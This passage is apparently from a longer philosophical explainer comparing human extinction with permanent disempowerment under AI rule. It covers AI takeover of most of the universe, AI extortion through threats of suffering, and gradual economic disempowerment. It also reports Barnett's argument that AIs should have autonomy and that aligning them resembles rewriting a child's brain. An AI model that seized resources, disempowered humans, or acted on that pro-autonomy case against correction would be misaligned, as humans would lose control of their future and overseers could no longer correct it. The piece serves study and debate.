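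Bostrom gave a reason to expect this pattern. He suggested that many civilisations that got the basics right would "over time asymptote to the optimal track", meaning they would keep improving until they were close to the best possible. *Beyond Existential Risk* replies that different groups may divide up space before this happens. A group that then discovers the best way to use resources can apply it only in its own territory. If value is proportional to resources, the future could achieve any fraction of the possible value, depending on how much territory such groups hold.

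Suppose AI systems are certain to take most of the universe and do nothing valuable with it, but humans can bargain for 5% instead of one galaxy. On a scale where the whole endowment is worth 100, the bargain raises the value of the future from almost 0 to 5. This is as good as reducing the risk of extinction by five percentage points if survival would lead to a future worth 100. But a future worth 5 counts as an existential catastrophe even at the 90% threshold, so someone who strictly followed maxipok would see no reason to bargain.

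The argument from divided resources is strongest when humans get a substantial share. A future in which humans get one galaxy in 4 billion is nearly worthless if value is proportional to resources, and nearly perfect if value levels off at about one star system. People who disagree about how value scales with resources therefore place the same outcome at opposite extremes, and neither view makes it an intermediate future.

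Someone who isn't sure which view is right might value one galaxy somewhere in between. If they give each view a 50% chance, and on both views rate extinction at 0 and the full endowment at 100, one galaxy is worth about 50, which is right at the 50% threshold for existential catastrophe.

This result depends on assuming that the full endowment has the same value on both views. We could instead assume that a small amount of resources, such as enough for one village, has the same value on both. The full endowment would then be worth about 4 × 10²⁰ star systems' worth of such villages if value keeps rising in proportion to resources, but only one star system's worth if value levels off with K at one star system. The proportional view dominates the average, and a single galaxy is again nearly worthless compared with the full endowment.

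MacAskill and Moorhouse think that the more plausible ways of comparing views with and without an upper limit on value give more influence to those without one, though they don't draw a firm conclusion. They object to setting the value of the full endowment at 100 on both views. In the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the universe was over a billion times larger than they had thought. Under this method, that discovery should have reduced the weight people gave to proportional value, in decisions about a fixed amount of resources, to less than a billionth of what it had been. That seems wrong, since the moral arguments hadn't changed.

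### What the AI systems do with everything else

The calculations so far have assumed that the AI systems do nothing valuable with their galaxies. If value is proportional to resources and counts wherever it occurs, what the AI systems do matters far more than what humans do with one galaxy. Even if they achieved only a thousandth of the value possible with their resources, they would create about 4 million times as much value as humans who used one galaxy perfectly. How much value AI civilisations would create is disputed.

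They could also create suffering. If they devoted one millionth of their resources to it, that would be about 4,000 galaxies. If a galaxy used to create suffering is as bad as the best use of a galaxy is good, this suffering would outweigh the best use of the human galaxy about 4,000 times over.

Even if value levels off, so that one human galaxy provides almost all the possible good, what happens in the rest of the universe can still matter. MacAskill and Moorhouse show that this depends on how goods and bads combine. Suppose the formula limits each separately and then adds the results, with K set at one star system for both. The human galaxy scores almost +100. One star system of suffering anywhere in the universe scores −50, and a galaxy of suffering scores almost −100, which cancels the human galaxy's score.

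The formula could instead subtract the suffering from the good and apply the limit to what remains. One star system of suffering would then hardly reduce the value of the human galaxy. But if a million galaxies of suffering exactly cancelled a million galaxies of happiness, the total would be 0, and filling one more star system with happy people would raise it to 50. It is hard to believe that so small a change could make the future half as good as it could be.

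If separate limits are more plausible, people who would be satisfied with one galaxy have a strong reason to care about the other galaxies. In a negotiation with AI systems, they should probably trade a lot of territory for a reliable ban on cruelty.

Some humans might willingly accept a small share. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine that most people want a common-sense utopia, while a smaller group wants to maximise total wellbeing. The majority could take the Milky Way and the minority everything else, and both would consider the result nearly ideal. If AI systems took the minority's share instead, the minority would like the division much less, unless the AI systems shared its aims.

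*Summary of 'Sharing the World With Digital Minds'*, a guide to an article by Carl Shulman and Bostrom, describes a related compromise in which digital minds get the vast majority of society's resources and humans get the rest. Digital minds could make society so much richer that both sides might accept this. For example, if they increased production a millionfold, a 0.01% share would give humans 100 times as much as they could have produced alone. The summary leaves open whether it would be morally permissible to aim for this outcome.

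The compromise works better for manufactured goods than for galaxies. AI systems can make more medicine and houses for everyone, but they can't create more matter, so humans can't use the galaxies that AI systems use. If humans could eventually have settled those galaxies, even a very generous supply of goods might not make up for losing them.

### Whether humans could keep their share

If the AI systems can take back the human share whenever they like, humans keep it permanently only if the systems never choose to do so. Suppose the chance that they do is one in a million each year, and that each year humans keep their share is equally valuable. Over a billion years, humans would keep it for an average of about a million years, or 0.1% of the time. Even if keeping one galaxy throughout would be enough for a nearly perfect future, the expected value would be only about 0.1% of a perfect future's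 value. For humans to expect to keep at least half the value, the yearly chance of losing their share would have to be below about 1.6 in a billion.

Humans might be safest with star systems of their own. If defending a star system is much easier than conquering one, which *Beyond Existential Risk* describes as plausible, a small human civilisation could hold its territory against far richer AI neighbours. The same advantage would stop humans from ever expanding, so the original division could become permanent.

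The Earth alone would be much harder to defend. If AI systems controlled the rest of the solar system, the distance between stars would not protect humans from them. The AI systems could block the Earth's sunlight without invading. However well humans ran their own affairs, they would keep the Earth only as long as the AI systems allowed it.

Nesov suggests that humanity's share could be a small portion of the computing power throughout the reachable universe rather than a separate place. People who lived as digital minds on machines run by AI systems would have no border to defend, and might not be able to tell whether they were still getting their full share.

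A treaty could help if humans could check that the AI systems enforcing it weren't loyal to one side. Humans would also need protection against extortion. An AI group could threaten to create suffering unless humans handed over some of their star systems, and humans might give up their territory piece by piece without being invaded.

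## How bad permanent disempowerment is compared with extinction

If AI systems left humans a secure home on Earth and took everything else, most people would think this far better than everyone dying. Bostrom calls permanent stagnation, flawed realization and subsequent ruination "of comparable seriousness" to extinction, because they could destroy similarly enormous amounts of expected value. His reasoning implies that the survival of billions of people in comfortable disempowerment makes very little difference to how bad the outcome is.

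### The case for near-equality

Bostrom estimates that the reachable universe could support 10⁵² lives, only 10¹⁶ of them on Earth. If humans live well on Earth but AI systems create nothing of value, the loss is only one part in 10³⁶ smaller than if humans went extinct. Even if the larger estimate has only a 1% chance of being right, the expected number of lives is 10⁵⁰, and those on Earth are still only one part in 10³⁴ of that.

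Bostrom gets this result from a deliberately simple theory of value. It assumes that a life usually has significant positive value, that two similar lives are worth twice as much as one, and that a life's value doesn't depend on when it occurs or whether the person already exists. He says these assumptions could be relaxed. People who think disempowerment is far less bad than extinction usually reject at least one of them.

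In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) compare outcomes by how long they last. They define a "persistent state" as one in which the world, once there, will probably stay for an extremely long time. Human extinction is a persistent state, and rule by a superintelligence could be another. They estimate that AI has at least a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe at least as bad as extinction over the coming century, and that $1 billion of careful spending would remove at least 1% of that risk. If the expected number of future beings is 10²⁴, every $100 spent does as much good as saving a trillion lives.

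They also try a much lower estimate of 10¹⁴ future lives, which leaves out digital minds and space settlement. Every $100 spent is then worth 100 lives, which is still good value. But comfortable disempowerment is no longer nearly as bad as extinction, because all 10¹⁴ lives could still be lived well on Earth under AI rule.

In his notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt says it probably shouldn't change people's actions much whether a takeover has a 10% or a 90% chance of causing extinction, since humans would lose control of the future either way. *Levels of Doom* argues that if AI systems turn out to care slightly about humans, many arguments that AI will kill everyone still support the conclusion that AI will disempower humanity. Someone who replies only that humans would survive hasn't shown that the outcome is acceptable.

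### Existing people keep their lives

An AI takeover that caused extinction would kill about 8 billion people, nearly all of whom want to go on living, while comfortable disempowerment might kill nobody. This is the most obvious reason to think such disempowerment would be far less bad, and people can accept it without any theory about the value of humanity's long-term future in space.

Someone who thinks permanent disempowerment is nearly as bad as extinction can reply that each of the 8 billion people alive today counts as much as any future person, and that future people vastly outnumber them. This view is consistent, but few parents would agree that their children's survival hardly affects how bad an outcome is.

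A more damaging reply is that many people could die even if the species survives. Greenblatt estimates that about 35% of people, or 2.8 billion, will die in a takeover that doesn't cause extinction. On his figures, avoiding extinction still saves about 5.2 billion lives on average, but the typical takeover with survivors is much worse than one that leaves everyone alive and comfortable.

### People who will never exist

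The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of Greaves and MacAskill's paper describes person-affecting views as being about "making lives good but not about making good lives". If AI systems take the other galaxies, the humans who might have lived there will never exist, so on these views their absence makes nobody worse off. Extinction still harms the 8 billion people it kills, while comfortable disempowerment may harm hardly anyone.

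Permanent disempowerment could even benefit people alive today. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, examines what follows if only existing people count. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient, and finds that even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting. Suppose someone can expect 40 more years of life without superintelligence and 1,400 years with one that cures ageing. If they care only about expected years of life, they should accept any risk of immediate death below about 97%. By the same measure, 1,400 comfortable years under AI rule are 35 times as good as 40 years under human control.

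In a discussion of *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, Bostrom says that, all things considered, he doesn't endorse this way of counting, though it may be part of a more plausible view. Most people care about more than how long they live. They want their children to do well and don't want the world to end, and some would give up many years of life to leave their grandchildren a say in the future.

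Person-affecting views also make extinction look less bad. If AI systems persuaded everyone to stop having children, and the last people died peacefully of old age, there might be nothing wrong with the result on these views. But what happens to people who live under AI rule would still matter. The Global Priorities Institute points out that this makes shaping superintelligence important even for someone who doesn't much mind an absence of future people. Unlike extinction, which would leave nobody to harm, miserable AI rule could harm thousands of generations.

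People born under AI rule would probably never have existed without it, so it is hard to argue that AI rule made them worse off. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem. Many person-affecting views avoid it by treating a miserable life as bad for the person living it, even if that person couldn't have had any other life. These views then strongly favour disempowerment over extinction only if people's comfort is likely to last.

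### Some chance of recovery

Humans who survive disempowerment might one day regain their influence. By Bostrom's estimates, a 1% chance of regaining the whole future equals an expected 10⁵⁰ lives. Even a chance of one in 10³⁰ equals an expected 10²² lives, a million times as many as could ever live on Earth. Someone who accepts the argument that disempowerment is nearly as bad as extinction should care much more about what survivors might regain than about how comfortably they live.

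The chance of recovery is a good reason to prefer survival to extinction, but it can't make much difference to how bad permanent disempowerment is. A 1% chance of recovery still leaves 99% of the expected loss. A 60% chance would make disempowerment far less bad than extinction, but few people would then call it permanent.

Human extinction might not be quite final. Bostrom considers whether another intelligent species could evolve during the billion years or so that the Earth stays habitable. He thinks this is far from certain, and less likely if the great apes die out too. The new species might also lack the qualities we have reason to value. If AI systems had caused the extinction, the new species would have to evolve on a planet those systems already controlled, so its prospects would be even worse.

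### Culture and relationships continue

Greaves notes that extinction might be enormously bad for reasons other than lost welfare, and cites work by the philosopher Samuel Scheffler, who argues that valuing something involves wanting it to last. For someone who thinks this way, extinction destroys nearly everything they value, but much of it would continue under disempowerment. If AI rule were comfortable, for example, people would still fall in love, raise children, tell jokes and sing.

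A large number of happy lives elsewhere is a poor substitute for the particular things a person wants to preserve. For example, a trillion happy strangers in another galaxy wouldn't replace human music for someone who wants it to survive.

Under permanent disempowerment, human culture could continue but lose much of its purpose. *Levels of Doom* describes a future in which AI systems let some humans grow into more powerful beings, but only in "purely ornamental roles". A physicist might spend a lifetime on a problem that AI systems had solved centuries earlier. A political movement might win over every human on Earth without changing any important decision. People still enjoy chess although computers play it better, so friendship, sport and most art would probably survive. Science, politics and exploration would lose more, because people do them partly to change the world or discover something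 new. For someone who cares mainly about family and friends, disempowerment would still be far less bad than extinction.

### Whether AI successors could make up for the loss

The comparison so far has assumed that AI systems create nothing of value. Barnett (2025) challenges this in *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy* and argues that peaceful human disempowerment could be good. In his scenario, humans lose most of their relative wealth, status and decision-making power, but AI systems don't kill them, impoverish them or take away all their rights. This is milder than the situation of the people of 2300 because humans and AI systems still share power, although the human share may become very small.

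Barnett compares humanity to the landowning aristocracy, which dominated most societies before the Industrial Revolution and lost that position over the next century or two. Many aristocrats invested in industry and did well. Others could still benefit from economic growth, since most of the new wealth didn't come at their expense. Ordinary people gained a great deal, so hardly anyone now regrets the aristocracy's decline. Barnett thinks AI systems could resemble those ordinary people, a large group whose interests the old rulers had ignored.

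Barnett argues that if AI systems have the kind of minds that entitle humans to freedom, they should not be denied it because they run on silicon. Parents let their children grow up, gain power and pursue aims the parents dislike. He asks readers to imagine parents who instead "align" a genetically engineered child to serve them, and rewrite its brain if it develops wishes of its own. Most people would be horrified, and he thinks much current talk of aligning AI is strikingly similar.

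The argument depends on AI systems having interests that matter morally. Barnett expects advanced AI systems to have preferences as rich as human ones and thinks there are good reasons to believe they may be conscious. Consciousness seems widespread among animals, so it might arise easily in AI systems that behave similarly. Guillaume Corlouer replied that an AI system might have sophisticated abilities but no experiences, and that nobody can rule this out without a working theory of consciousness. If an AI system has no experiences, satisfying its preferences might have no value. Barnett leans towards preference utilitarianism, which gives moral weight to preferences themselves, so this objection is weaker against his view than against one that values only experiences.

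### What happened to aristocrats and kings

Duvenaud uses the same history as a warning. He told Wiblin that English aristocrats owned the land, had the political connections and could see industry growing around them, yet mostly missed out on the new wealth. As he understands it, they ended up slightly poorer in absolute terms while the country became much richer. Kings who once had absolute power became figureheads. Humans might similarly own an AI economy at first but lose control of it.

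Discussing Kulveit and colleagues' account of gradual disempowerment, Barnett argued that humans could live off their land, businesses and investments. Ian Turner replied that AI systems would presumably be better investors and might eventually own everything. Suppose humans start with 99% of all wealth and earn 5% a year, while AI systems start with 1% and earn 10%, and neither side spends anything. The AI systems would own half of all wealth after about 99 years and 99% after about 198 years. By then, humans would own only about 1% of all wealth but would be more than 15,000 times richer than when they started.

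This result supports Barnett as long as growth continues and humans can buy what they need. But the amount of land can't grow 15,000-fold. Duvenaud expects a long and pleasant period of cheap goods and luxury apartments, then a dangerous one in which land, energy or some other basic resource becomes scarce. An acre that supports a few human families could instead run millions of digital minds, and a government might come to see leaving it to the humans as "criminally decadent". Industrialists had no such reason to take a duke's estate. Duvenaud admits that humans might receive a small income forever, and that he has no decisive argument that they would lose out.

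Barnett relies on the law to protect disempowered humans. Any individual today is much weaker than the rest of society, but most people don't live in fear of robbery or murder, because the law protects them. Turner asked whether chimpanzees or dolphins could have set up a legal system that kept humans out of their habitats. Human law works partly because almost everyone needs its protection, including those who enforce it. AI systems might need laws to deal with one another but have no reason to extend them to humans.

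Lukas Finnveden, a co-author of *AGI and Lock-in*, raised a different difficulty, which is that ordinary people gained wealth relative to the aristocracy by earning wages, but AI systems are so easy to copy that competition could push their wages down to the cost of running them. Barnett replied that AI systems might earn more than this before they became common, or if regulation limited their numbers. If Finnveden is right, AI systems might never gain much wealth through lawful work, which would make Barnett's peaceful transition less likely without making a violent one harder.

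The history of the aristocracy shows that a ruling group can lose power without its members suffering much. It is weaker evidence that humans would be safe after losing power to AI systems, because aristocrats could join the new society as workers, investors and voters. Barnett suggests that people could join AI society by uploading and upgrading their minds, but nobody knows whether that is possible or whether AI systems would allow it.

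### Why AI successors matter after extinction too

Even if Barnett is right about the value of AI minds, that value doesn't by itself make disempowerment better than extinction, because AI systems could build the same civilisation after killing everyone. Suppose the best human future is worth 100, an AI civilisation 40, and a comfortable human population on Earth 0.001. Extinction by AI then leaves a future worth 40, and disempowerment leaves one worth 40.001. If the AI civilisation is worth nothing, the figures are 0 and 0.001. In both cases, the difference is the value of the human survivors.

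Greaves and MacAskill note that a superintelligence might settle the stars and create an enormous workforce of AI systems, whose lives could matter morally. It could do this whether it kept humans powerless or eliminated them. An asteroid that wiped out humanity would leave no such civilisation behind, so the possible value of AI successors is a reason to think extinction by asteroid is worse than extinction by AI.

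Barnett defends only peaceful disempowerment, so he can condemn a takeover that kills people. That objection applies to the killing and doesn't imply that what the AI systems build afterwards is any less valuable.

Human survival could still be evidence that the AI civilisation is good. AI systems that spare humans probably have more humane values than systems that don't, and may treat other minds better too. But protecting humans from indifferent AI systems, say by hiding a few thousand people in a distant colony, wouldn't improve anything else those systems did.

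Duvenaud argues that people don't have to choose between human interests and a good future. If humans stay in control and decide that an AI civilisation would be wonderful, they can create one. He thinks it would be very strange for an accidental loss of control to lead to a result they would endorse. Wiblin objects that AI systems might do something objectively valuable that no human would have endorsed. Duvenaud doesn't believe in moral truths independent of what people think, so he doesn't accept that possibility in the same way.

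A piece from Forethought takes a position between Barnett's and Duvenaud's. It recommends aiming for an eventual handover to AI systems that think deeply about what is good and act on their conclusions, even if those conclusions differ greatly from current practice. It treats the wrong kind of handover as the main danger. On that view, losing control to careless or indifferent AI systems is bad largely because it prevents a better handover later.

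### When survival could be worse

Some lives may be so bad that it would be better not to live them. If AI systems kept people on Earth in such conditions for a billion years, all 10¹⁶ lives in Bostrom's estimate could be miserable, while extinction would cut short 8 billion. Greenblatt thinks fates worse than death are possible, for example if an AI system used people's suffering as a threat against someone who cared about them.

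If 10¹⁶ happy lives are too few to make comfortable disempowerment much better than extinction, then by the same reasoning 10¹⁶ miserable lives are too few to make harsh confinement much worse than extinction. Anyone who finds the conclusion about miserable lives impossible to believe has some reason to doubt the claim about happy lives too.

How long the misery lasted would depend partly on whether people could refuse to have children. If they could, a confined population might choose to die out within a century. If the rulers bred humans or created new ones, people could not end the misery this way.

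### How the moral positions compare

The table compares three simplified outcomes. In extinction, AI systems kill everyone quickly. In comfortable disempowerment, nobody dies in the takeover and people live well on Earth indefinitely. In harsh confinement, AI systems keep people in lives not worth living for a billion years. The AI systems' own civilisation is given no value in any row except the last.

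| Moral position | Extinction | Comfortable disempowerment | Harsh confinement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total welfare counts, in proportion to resources | Total loss | Almost the same loss | Very slightly worse than extinction |
| Total welfare counts, but levels off well below what the Earth can provide | Total loss | Small loss | Much worse than extinction |
| Only harm to actual people counts | Very bad for the 8 billion who die | Mild harm, or a benefit | Much worse than extinction if miserable lives count as harm |
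| Preventing suffering comes first | Bad if painful, but ends human suffering | Better or worse than extinction, depending on how much people still suffer | Much worse than extinction |
| Human influence over the future matters most | Total loss | Total loss | Total loss |
| Human culture and relationships matter most | Total loss | Small or moderate loss | Nearly total loss |
| Human and AI minds count equally, in proportion to resources | Depends on the AI civilisation | Almost the same as extinction | Almost the same as extinction |

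Many people hold a mixture of these positions. Someone might care about total welfare, give extra weight to people already alive, and value human influence for its own sake. They would probably consider comfortable disempowerment much better than extinction but still an immense loss.

### Which disagreements are about facts

Several of these disputes concern what would happen: how many people a takeover would kill, whether AI systems would respect human property once land became scarce, and whether humans would have any real chance of regaining power. Better evidence could in principle settle them, although some of it would arrive too late to be useful. Historians can already investigate, for example, whether aristocrats became poorer during the Industrial Revolution.

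Other disputes would remain even if everyone knew what would happen over the next billion years, such as whether people who never exist have lost anything, whether a billionth happy galaxy is worth as much as the first, and whether humans should give special weight to their own culture. AI consciousness is harder to classify because whether AI systems have experiences seems to be a question of fact, but observing their behavior might never answer it. Whether preferences matter without experiences is a question of value.

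A commenter on Dung's paper complained that "disempowerment" covers both outcomes they considered acceptable and much worse ones. People may therefore disagree about how bad disempowerment is partly because they are imagining different outcomes.

People can agree on every fact and still make different choices. Suppose that an AI takeover has a 20% chance of happening and that Greenblatt's estimates of the deaths it would cause are right. One plan lowers the chance of takeover to 18%. A second leaves it at 20% but makes AI systems care slightly more about humans, so that a takeover has a 5% chance of causing extinction instead of 25%. The first plan saves about 82 million lives on average and raises humanity's chance of keeping control of the future by two percentage points. The second saves about 208 million lives on average but does almost nothing to keep humans in control. Someone who counts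 only the people now alive should choose the second plan, while someone who accepts near-equality should choose the first.
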